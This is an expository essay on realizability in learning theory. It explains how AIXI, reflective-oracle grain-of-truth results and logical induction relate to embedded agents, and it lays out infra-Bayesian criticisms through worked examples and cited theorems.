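# Infra-Bayesian objections to realizability in logical induction and grain-of-truth results

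## Background: priors that must contain the truth, and agents inside the world they model

Realizability is the assumption, common in the mathematics of learning, that the process behind a learner's observations is one of the hypotheses the learner started with. Many of the strongest theorems about ideal reasoners depend on it. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that does not assume realizability. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the first full account in 2020, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that realizability usually gives only a toy model of an embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. If this is right, the problem also affects two earlier theories, reflective oracles and logical induction, which other researchers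 had presented as progress on such agents.

### Learning by reweighting hypotheses

A Bayesian learner begins with a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which it gives positive prior weight. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every sequence of observations. The learner forecasts with a Bayesian mixture, which is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If a hypothesis gave the observation probability zero, its weight stays at zero from then on. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of such learners, lists only one strong assumption behind the mixture, that the true environment is in the class.

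This assumption gives strong guarantees because of a simple inequality. If μ is the true environment, w is its prior weight, and ξ is the mixture, then ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every finite string of observations x, because w·μ(x) is one of the non-negative terms that sum to ξ(x). Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the standard name for this property, dominance. A forecaster's log loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. Dominance means that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start by at most ln(1/w), however long the data run. For a prior weight of one in a million, the excess is at most about 13.8 units. Because this finite bound covers infinitely many forecasts, almost no excess loss is left for the late ones, so the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

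Solomonoff induction uses programs as hypotheses and gives shorter programs more weight. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the classic bound that if a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of squared errors over the infinite sequence is at most about 0.35k plus a constant.

The inequality holds for every member of the class, true or false, so the learner never predicts much worse than its best hypothesis. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) concludes that if the mixture predicts badly, the class contains no good model. Under realizability, the class contains the truth, so predicting nearly as well as the best hypothesis means being nearly right.

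### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this scheme from forecasting to action. At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The hypotheses are roughly all the programs that could serve as the environment, and a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ. To choose an action, AIXI discards every program that fails to reproduce the history so far. It then computes the rewards the remaining programs would return for each possible continuation, averages them by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step.

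The class is so large that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls the assumption that it contains the true environment "rather weak". But with a class this large, AIXI is not computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class.

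*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes AIXI's predictions from its actions when the world is outside its hypothesis class. The predictions still have bounded loss relative to every computable predictor, so on their reading AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, only that all rival algorithms are. The existing optimality results for its actions, however, all assume realizability. Even when realizability holds, convergence covers only what happens along the path the agent takes, and the agent can keep false beliefs about the paths it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a case in which AIXI follows a given policy forever, as long as that policy earns tolerable reward, although a better one exists.

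### Other agents and the grain of truth

Realizability is harder to arrange when the environment contains other learners, because what they do depends on what they expect. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows their own payoffs, holds a private belief about how the others play, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer said that beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player's belief gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Under this condition, even if no player starts with the right belief, the players come to predict future play accurately and end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.

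Each player's best response is itself one of the strategies the others must have thought possible. Grain of truth, the multi-agent form of realizability, therefore has two requirements: each agent's prior must give weight to what the others really do, and the agent's own best policy must stay inside the same class of strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trivial way to meet both, which is to pick an equilibrium and let each player's class contain only the equilibrium strategy, but then the players learn nothing. Rich classes are harder. If the class is all computable strategies, a best response to a mixture over the whole class may not be computable, and so may fall outside it. For two decades game theorists had only small classes and impossibility results, until reflective oracles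 (randomizing oracles that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle) gave a general solution.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, realizability may be an unrealistic assumption for a single learner, but one can usually make it without contradiction, whereas in a game the assumption may be inconsistent.

### A learner with two coins

A small example shows what goes wrong when the truth is missing from the prior. In a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit is 0, and half of the odd-numbered bits are 1, in no pattern that the learner can model. The learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under one, every bit is the toss of a coin with a 0.2 chance of a 1, and under the other, that chance is 0.6.

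Each 0 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.2 coin by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each 1 divides them by 0.6/0.2 = 3. After 40 bits with 10 ones, the odds are 2^30/3^10, or about 18,000 to 1. Although this looks like successful learning from the inside, the learner still gives the next even bit a 20% chance of being 1, and it will do the same after four million bits. Before every even bit, a bettor could sell it a 20-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 1, and would never have to pay out.

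Suppose the prior also includes a third hypothesis, under which even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair tosses. It gets one thousandth of the prior weight, and the two coins split the rest. After the same 40 bits, the posterior odds favor it over the 0.2 coin by about 15 to 1, and its lead grows with further bits. The problem was therefore the limited hypothesis class, not the updating rule.

The two-coin learner settles down, but Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, describes a learner that never does. It assumes a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and watches one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, it assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome it has just been seeing, but that outcome doesn't appear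 at all in the next run. Its forecasts therefore swing back and forth forever. When heads and tails alternate, the same learner converges on one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast its hypothesis class allows. So leaving the truth out of the prior can be nearly harmless or ruinous, and the learner has no guarantee of which.

A richer hypothesis class does not always solve the Bayesian's problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy used a close relative of the two-coin example, with some bits fixed at 0 and the rest possibly uncomputable, and argued that Bayesians are dogmatic in believing the world to be computationally simple. They give this belief probability one because every hypothesis they hold takes little computation, and the belief is false. Kosoy proposed using a partial hypothesis, which constrains the regular bits and leaves the others open.

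This claim does not hold for every Bayesian mixture, though. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which some bits follow a computable rule and the others are unrestricted. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover such sequences, because they need not come from a computable process. They proved that Solomonoff induction still learns the rule if it is normalized. (The raw mixture assigns some probability to the sequence stopping, because some programs halt or loop; normalizing rescales the rest.) Without normalization, it can fail to learn even the rule that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it.

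The errors on the rule-governed bits go to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since shown that their sum can be infinite, even for the rule "every even bit is 0", if an adversary chooses the odd bits. Kusum extended the positive result to rules that fix only a probability or a range of probabilities, using a mixture over programs with a reflective oracle as the predictor. None of these predictors is computable, so the results don't answer Kosoy's objection as it applies to learners that could actually run.

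### Why an embedded agent cannot count on realizability

Limited computing power is the more obvious obstacle. A learner can only use hypotheses whose predictions it is able to compute. The world contains the learner and everything else, which may include agents that compute far more than the learner does. An exact account of the world therefore takes at least as much computation as running the learner, plus a great deal more, so the learner cannot use it as a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy compare this to Solomonoff induction, which needs a halting oracle (a device that determines whether any given program ever stops), while none of the hypotheses it considers contains one.

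A reader of Gelb's introduction objected that a learner need not run a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose a hidden rule labels each network with the size of either its largest group of points that are all linked to one another or its largest group in which no two are linked. No efficient learner can be expected to compute either number in general. But a learner that may choose its own questions can submit a network of n points, all linked, and identify the rule by whether the label is n or 1. Someone replying under the same post accepted the example but called the point mostly immaterial. They argued that an agent that starts out knowing little needs a very broad class of hypotheses, and that it seems extremely implausible that such a class could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right to me for realistic agents, but it is a plausibility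 judgement, not a theorem.

The reply is plausible for realistic agents, but it is not a theorem. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still work out their consequences only roughly. Its hypothesis class would then contain the truth in a loose sense, but this is not enough for the convergence theorems, which require each hypothesis to assign a definite probability to every observation.

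Self-reference is the other obstacle, and extra computing power does not remove it. No program can correctly predict every agent in a class if one of those agents can run the program on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. If the program makes its prediction by simulating that agent, the agent simulates the program in turn, and neither finishes. Demski and Garrabrant compare the task to mapping a road that is still under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Randomness avoids the problem in some cases. In rock-paper-scissors, a forecast that gives each move a probability of one third can remain correct even when both players know it. Reflective oracles also use randomness to avoid the problem.

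Wyeth and Hutter looked at whether an agent is harmed by not fitting in its own class. They studied a variant of AIXI that models its own actions as well as its observations. Because a process outside the class produces those actions, they treated the actions as chosen by an adversary. In an environment that echoes each action back as the reward, some action sequences prevent the unnormalized version from ever securely learning the echo. Normalizing fixes this for deterministic environments. Realizability certainly fails here, but the harm is uncertain because no one knows whether the agent's own policy would ever produce those sequences.

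### The agent's place in the world

AIXI also belongs to the Cartesian framework, in which a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment and only actions and observations cross it. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player.

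Naturalized induction is learning by an agent that treats itself as a physical part of the world it learns about. Besides a correct theory of physics, such an agent needs a bridge rule, which connects physical states with the agent's own observations and actions.

Against this background, the case that reflective oracles and logical induction leave embedded agency unsolved divides into three charges, and each could hold while the others fail:

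1. Reflective oracles do secure a true hypothesis, but only for agents that no computable world could contain.
2. Logical induction, a method of pricing mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader with bounded losses can make unbounded profit, needs no true hypothesis, but it comes without guarantees for an agent that has to act.
3. Neither tells an agent where in the physical world it is.

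## Reflective oracles: how a prior can contain agents like its owner

Infra-Bayesian critics of reflective oracles accept that the oracles solve the problem they were designed for. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a decision theory in which an agent treats other players as ordinary parts of its environment, like rocks or clouds. Self-reference makes this impossible if the agents and the environment are all plain programs. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to build a very large hypothesis class that contains the agents who reason with it.

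### Why the best policy keeps leaving the class

Leike and colleagues begin with a small class of policies that does have a grain of truth. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever. In each round, each agent gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. All but one of the policies cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The remaining policy has no fixed round and starts defecting only after the opponent does.

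An agent that expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until it thinks the opponent will soon defect, and then to defect first. It never cooperates again, because no opponent in the class forgives a defection. This policy is also in the class, whatever weights the agent started with. So two such agents each have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

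The next policy to add is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If an agent defects because it wrongly expects its opponent to defect, the opponent will punish it in the next round, whether that opponent plays tit-for-tat or one of the unforgiving policies. The agent could defect from then on and get 1/4 per round, or it could cooperate during the punishment to see whether the opponent returns to cooperation. Compared with defecting, this test loses half a point over two rounds against an unforgiving opponent, but gains half a point in every round after the first against tit-for-tat. A patient agent will therefore try it even if it thinks tit-for-tat unlikely.

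An agent that does this defects unprompted and later goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat never defects unprompted, and the other policies never go back to cooperating, so the best policy lies outside the class. Adding it to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then changes. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers.

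Game theorists had already proved two general results of this kind. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) studied repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the rest, and in which a player can secure more by replying to the opponent's move than by committing to a move of its own. In these games, no class of policies can meet all of the following conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
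- The class stays closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best response inside the class.
- For every randomizing policy, the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing policy gives some minimum probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the players' payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if both sides have exactly the same expected value. After the random change, an exact tie has probability zero, so rational players stop randomizing. If they could then predict each other, the loser would switch sides. Foster and Young concluded that, with probability one, the players neither learn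 to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Giving the agent an ordinary oracle, such as one that decides whether programs halt, does not close the gap. Kusum explains that for any deterministic oracle, the best predictor over the hypotheses the oracle makes available is not itself computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also makes new hypotheses available, and it cannot compute the best predictor over this larger class.

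Reflective oracles avoid this regress by giving up some answers. A query has three parts: a program T, an input x and a rational number p. It asks whether T, when it runs on x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
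2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This happens if T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. It can also happen if T sometimes runs forever, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 then sum to less than one.

Leike and colleagues test the definition on a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so condition 1 requires q = 1, a contradiction. If q is above 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time, so condition 2 requires q = 0, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer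 this query with a fair coin toss. That answer is consistent with the definition because the program then outputs each bit half the time and neither condition applies.

A program that defeats every deterministic oracle therefore doesn't rule out a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument, the same kind used to prove that Nash equilibria exist in games, to show that one oracle can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once. The argument doesn't provide a method for finding that oracle.

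### From the oracle to a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues then build their solution in four steps.

The first is the environment class, which consists of the environments defined by programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle. Some of these programs sometimes fail to halt, and for them the oracle fills in the missing probability. Querying the oracle about the same program with different values of p narrows down the point at which the answers change from 1 to 0, and that point is used as the program's probability of outputting 1. Every program therefore yields proper probabilities. The class contains every computable environment and, as Wyeth and colleagues note, others as well.

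The Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class, because a program with the oracle can produce it (Proposition 20). Updating the mixture's weights after a new observation requires dividing by the probability it assigned to the history so far. A program can get this probability by querying the oracle about the mixture itself. The query avoids circularity because it concerns a shorter history than the current one. The mixture also dominates every member of the class, so its predictions have the same convergence guarantee that Solomonoff induction has for computable environments.

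The third step is choosing an action. For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can approximate the expected reward of each action to any desired precision. But approximation alone can't establish that two values are equal, since values that agree to a million digits may still differ. Leike and colleagues therefore write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two available actions, and query the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. So every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can carry out (Theorem 22).

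The mixture is in the class, and every environment in the class has an optimal policy computable with the oracle, so the mixture's optimal policy is computable with the oracle too (Corollary 24). A computable game in which the other players are Bayesian agents of this same kind is therefore also an environment in the class. Each agent gives it positive prior weight, so each has a grain of truth.

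Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates its condition on deterministic policies. At round t, a policy can query the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at its round it takes an action to which the contrary policy gives probability zero. Foster and Young's result does not apply either, since the class is countable and so cannot cover payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it assigns the missing probability of programs that don't halt, and this affects the values of actions. Avoiding Foster and Young's result therefore depends on payoffs that a program with the oracle can compute.

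Leike and colleagues also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, but without a bound on how far off each one is (Theorem 6). Their program searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k answers only the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k. The program can check in finite time whether such an oracle is consistent so far, by running each program in those queries for k steps. It then looks for a consistent extension to k + 1 queries and backtracks if none exists. Each level has only finitely many options, so any given answer is revised finitely many times before it settles, but the program can't detect which revision is the last.

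A reflective oracle therefore can't decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could use that ability to compute the oracle's answer about the program's own behavior and do the opposite, and the oracle couldn't avoid the contradiction by randomizing.

### True beliefs and bad play

A grain of truth doesn't ensure good play, as Leike and colleagues show with repeated matching pennies. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. Player 2, who wins when they differ, always shows heads. Player 1 therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. If the other player's pattern stayed the same, player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

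Both players can nevertheless be Bayes-optimal with a grain of truth. Neither knows that the game is matching pennies. Each has what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, which gives very high probability to environments where any departure from the current policy brings zero reward forever. Since the current policy keeps yielding a reward of 2/3 or 1/3, neither player ever expects so little from it that a change seems worth the risk. Neither therefore gets the evidence that would correct its prior, even though the true environment has positive weight throughout. AIXI can fail in the same way, so the oracle doesn't cause the problem, but it doesn't solve it either.

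Thompson sampling restores convergence by making the agent explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment long enough to cover nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward, then draws again. Any environment with positive weight is sometimes drawn, so a dogmatic prior can't keep the agent on one policy forever. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players in any computable game do this, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of its best response tends to one.

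*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, applies this to matching pennies. Either player can average 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so the best response is always worth at least that much. Once both players are within ε of their best responses, each gets at least 1/2 − ε. Their rewards sum to one, so neither gets more than 1/2 + ε. Both players must then be choosing almost at random most of the time, because a clear habit in either would let the other earn more than that.

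The thesis also describes limits to this guarantee. The players typically don't learn what would happen on paths that neither of them takes, so they may respond badly if play later reaches one. Two Thompson samplers also may not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection by both is also a Nash equilibrium.

### What the later paper corrected

Kalai and Lehrer's original theorem covered known repeated games, with no added exploration. The 2016 paper stated that its class made the theorem apply immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved this solution fully correctly. The 2016 paper never explicitly constructed the class of strategies needed to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and it said that all players must know the others are Bayesian, which the theorem does not require.

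The later paper supplies the missing class, which consists of all strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out. It constructs a strategy in this class that dominates all the others, and each player uses this strategy as its model of every opponent. Each player's model of the game is then computable with the oracle, and so is its best response. That best response is therefore in the class, so the other players' beliefs already give it weight. This means Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and with probability one, play in a known, computable repeated game eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

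This result is surprising in games such as matching pennies, where the only equilibrium requires players to randomize, because a Bayesian agent never has a reason of its own to do so. Here the randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random when two actions tie.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues keep the convergence theorem for Thompson sampling but require that the prior's weights sum to one and that a program with the oracle can estimate them to any chosen precision. Priors that favor short programs often have weights that sum to less than one. The 2016 paper called this unimportant, which is true for a Bayesian mixture because the oracle can fill in what is missing. But a Thompson sampler has to draw an actual environment, and the draw may never finish if the weights sum to less than one. With a prior that meets both requirements, the players need not know at the start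 that they have opponents.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a related oracle to secure a grain of truth for agents that also predict their own actions.

### Could a computable world contain these agents?

The infra-Bayesian objection is that these theorems don't apply to agents in a computable world. The hypothesis class contains every computable world, so if ours is computable, the true hypothesis is in the class and realizability holds. But an agent needs a reflective oracle to reason over the class, and no program can compute one.

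No construction can remove this difficulty, because for any computable forecaster, some computable environment can run it and always output the bit it considers less likely. After 20 bits, the forecaster has given the string a probability below one in a million, while the environment gave it probability one. The forecaster's probability keeps shrinking toward zero, but dominance requires it to stay above the environment's positive prior weight. Any agent whose prior covers all computable worlds must therefore be uncomputable, with or without a reflective oracle.

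The matching-pennies example contains an exception. Both players are Bayes-optimal for their dogmatic priors over the whole class, yet a trivial program could play heads, heads, tails forever. A computable world can therefore contain something that behaves as one of these agents would, although it can't contain the reasoning that makes the behavior optimal. The exception arises where the prior is so dogmatic that the grain of truth doesn't help the agent.

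Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is purely theoretical. They suggest that practical methods could follow because the oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it and therefore also the policies in their theorems. Wyeth and colleagues say that limit computability makes the grain of truth "at least distantly plausible" as an assumption about people.

This reply is limited because an agent that acts at a definite time has to stop the approximation at some finite stage, without knowing how far its answers then are from the final ones. The convergence theorems concern the policies that the approximations approach in the limit. Neither paper proves that agents who stop early have a grain of truth about one another, or that they converge to anything. These agents are also computable, so by the argument above they can't cover all computable worlds. They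 would need a smaller class that still contained agents like themselves, which is the original problem.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, makes the most direct attempt at a smaller class. It restricts the oracle to questions about programs that run for a short enough time and may query the same oracle. This variant is computable. The post says it can "probably" support a reflective version of AIXItl, a form of AIXI with limits on the time and length of its programs, but does not construct one.

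Even if someone did, the agent would still have to get the oracle's answers from somewhere. If a program could compute the oracle's answer about itself within the time limit, instead of asking for it, the program could do the opposite and make the answer wrong. Computing the oracle must therefore take longer than the limit allows, so an agent that computes it falls outside the class of programs the agent can reason about. Perhaps a computable world could contain a slower machine that answers queries for all the agents in it. The agents could then model one another, but not how the machine works.

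So the charge is correct about the agents in the theorems, and the reply about approximation doesn't answer it. But nobody has shown that bounded agents can't have a useful grain of truth over some narrower class. For example, the tiny prisoner's dilemma class without tit-for-tat has a grain of truth, and a program can play every policy in it.

### One oracle for everyone

The theorems also assume that all players consult the same oracle. This would be a problem even if oracles were easy to compute, because more than one oracle can be consistent with the same programs. Suppose two drivers each run a program that asks the oracle whether the other will keep right with probability greater than 1/2, then keeps right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. An oracle that answers yes about both drivers is consistent, since both then keep right. An oracle that answers no about both is also consistent,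 and so is one that tosses a fair coin for each answer. Wyeth and colleagues prove that any consistent set of answers for a closed group of programs like this one extends to a full reflective oracle.

The drivers pass safely if they use the same oracle and crash if they use different ones. When they crash, each driver's oracle correctly predicts what the other driver's program would do with that same oracle, but the other driver is using a different one. In a repeated game, a driver could soon learn that this opponent always keeps left, because that policy is simple. But in general, a policy that depends on one reflective oracle may not be computable with another, and the opponent's prior would then give it no weight.

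Many games have several equilibria, and a shared oracle fixes before play begins which answers all players will treat as correct. The players would otherwise have to settle this among themselves. The theorems show that learning leads to equilibrium, but only for players who already share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see how one could justify it. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself avoids the difficulty, because it can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment. The assumption has no such support for agents with different designers and no shared history.

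## Logical induction: what it guarantees without a true hypothesis

A program can run a logical inductor, so the objection that no computable world could contain the reasoner does not apply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) aims to describe how to reason well about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, and a coherent reasoner must consider a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

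### Prices, proofs and traders

The construction begins with a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A market runs alongside it and gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.

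A trader is a program that takes the date and the price history as input and places orders at the day's prices. It is efficiently computable if it prepares its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

Since the process never settles some sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every possible "world", meaning every assignment of true or false to all sentences that doesn't contradict, by propositional logic, anything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over time and across these worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

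A trader can profit without determining which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten shares of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If the deductive process later proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if the process never proves either one.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. A trader whose orders are continuous, and who buys at low prices and sells at high ones, must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the inductor's price converges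 to 50 cents. Similarly, a reflective oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin when asked about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders and let the k-th join on day k. They make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), and the weighted sum of all the copies acts as one big trader. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing in any world. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which it can gain nothing, and a program can find a good enough approximation to them.

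The big trader's profit is therefore bounded. If some trader could exploit the market, the big trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could cost it at most $2. The big trader's profit would then be unlimited, contradicting this bound.

### A far digit of π

One example is the sequence whose n-th sentence is "the Ack(n, n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack grows so quickly that the deductive process needs far more than n days to settle the n-th sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to 10 cents if the digits look random to the traders. This means that no efficient rule for picking out sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, selects a subsequence in which the long-run share of sevens differs from one in ten. Each sentence's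 price later moves to $0 or $1, after the deductive process has computed the digit.

Suppose the market instead keeps offering these sentences at 6 cents. A trader can buy whenever the price is below 8 cents, while never holding more than one unsettled share in total. It doesn't need to know when a sentence will be settled, since it can keep checking which of its purchases the process has settled. After a thousand purchases it has spent $60, and about a hundred of the shares have paid a dollar each, so it is roughly $40 ahead. An unlucky start can cost it only a finite amount, because its purchases are one of the selections in which one sentence in ten must eventually come out true. Its profit is unbounded, so this market is not a logical inductor. If the price stays too high, a trader can sell in the same way.

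This works only for digits of π that are too far out to compute by day n. A trader can compute the n-th digit by day n, so the inductor's price on day n for the sentence "the n-th digit is a 7" must approach the sentence's truth value.

The same trading strategy shows that an inductor can price claims highly before they are proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and the axioms can't prove this in general but can prove it for each input separately, by running the program. A trader who buys these individual claims when they are cheap is always paid eventually, so the price of the n-th claim on day n must approach $1, however long the program takes on input n.

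### Does logical induction assume realizability?

Logical induction does not need the truth in its prior, so it is a mistake to group it with AIXI as a theory that does. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, use AIXI as their example of the realizable setting and say that logical inductors "operate in the nonrealizable setting".

The difference lies in what a trader has to do. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation, but a trader can bet on one regularity and ignore everything else. In a logical inductor, the bettor who sold the two-coin learner worthless tickets on the even bits, which were always 0, is one of the traders. The price of "the next even bit is a 1" must therefore go to zero, whether or not any trader can model the odd bits. (Kosoy's 2017 paper on incomplete models develops this idea.)

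Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the deductive process could report the bits of a webcam image instead of theorems, or alongside them, so the framework isn't limited to mathematics. Its definition does require the deductive process to be computable, a condition that resembles realizability. Read strictly, this means that the observations come from a computable source. But no trader has to contain a model of that source. The condition can also be relaxed, since Garrabrant (2017) notes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that one can easily give the process and the traders access to an oracle.

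The inductor may still miss a pattern that only an inefficient program could find. This limitation is much weaker than needing a complete and correct hypothesis, and any reasoner with bounded computing power would seem to share it.

A logical inductor's limiting prices also dominate Solomonoff's universal mixture, but not the reverse. They give every finite string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the mixture gives it. No program can compute these limiting prices exactly, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) qualify the claim accordingly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, writing that inductors perform universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

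### Guarantees without dates

The logical induction criterion sets no bound on how long a logical inductor takes to reach reasonable prices. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we do this on any finite number of days, so the criterion by itself doesn't constrain the price of any sentence on any particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. If such a program existed, one could find out whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first search, for a proof, succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, checking whether the price is ever more than the margin below $1 after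 the computed day. It succeeds if the sentence is not a theorem, because the price then converges to something below $1. Together the searches would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

Their algorithm also has a different kind of finite bound. Because the big trader's total profit is bounded, the copy of trader k with budget b can never make more than a constant multiple of 2^(k+b) dollars. This resembles the Bayesian bound of ln(1/w) on excess loss, because earlier traders are like hypotheses with a larger prior weight w. But the trader's bound grows exponentially in k, and it limits how much money the trader can make but doesn't determine when the market will stop making mistakes.

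An agent that has to act on a given day therefore can't tell how good its current answer is, much like an agent with an approximate reflective oracle.

### Why good prices do not make good actions

Even though logical induction doesn't need a true hypothesis, Kosoy argues that it has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it observes and the rewards it receives, and that it doesn't reproduce updateless decision theory in any non-trivial way. In her view, it doesn't solve the problems infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve. Garrabrant and colleagues would not dispute the point about reinforcement learning, since they write that their algorithm "is not a decision-making algorithm".

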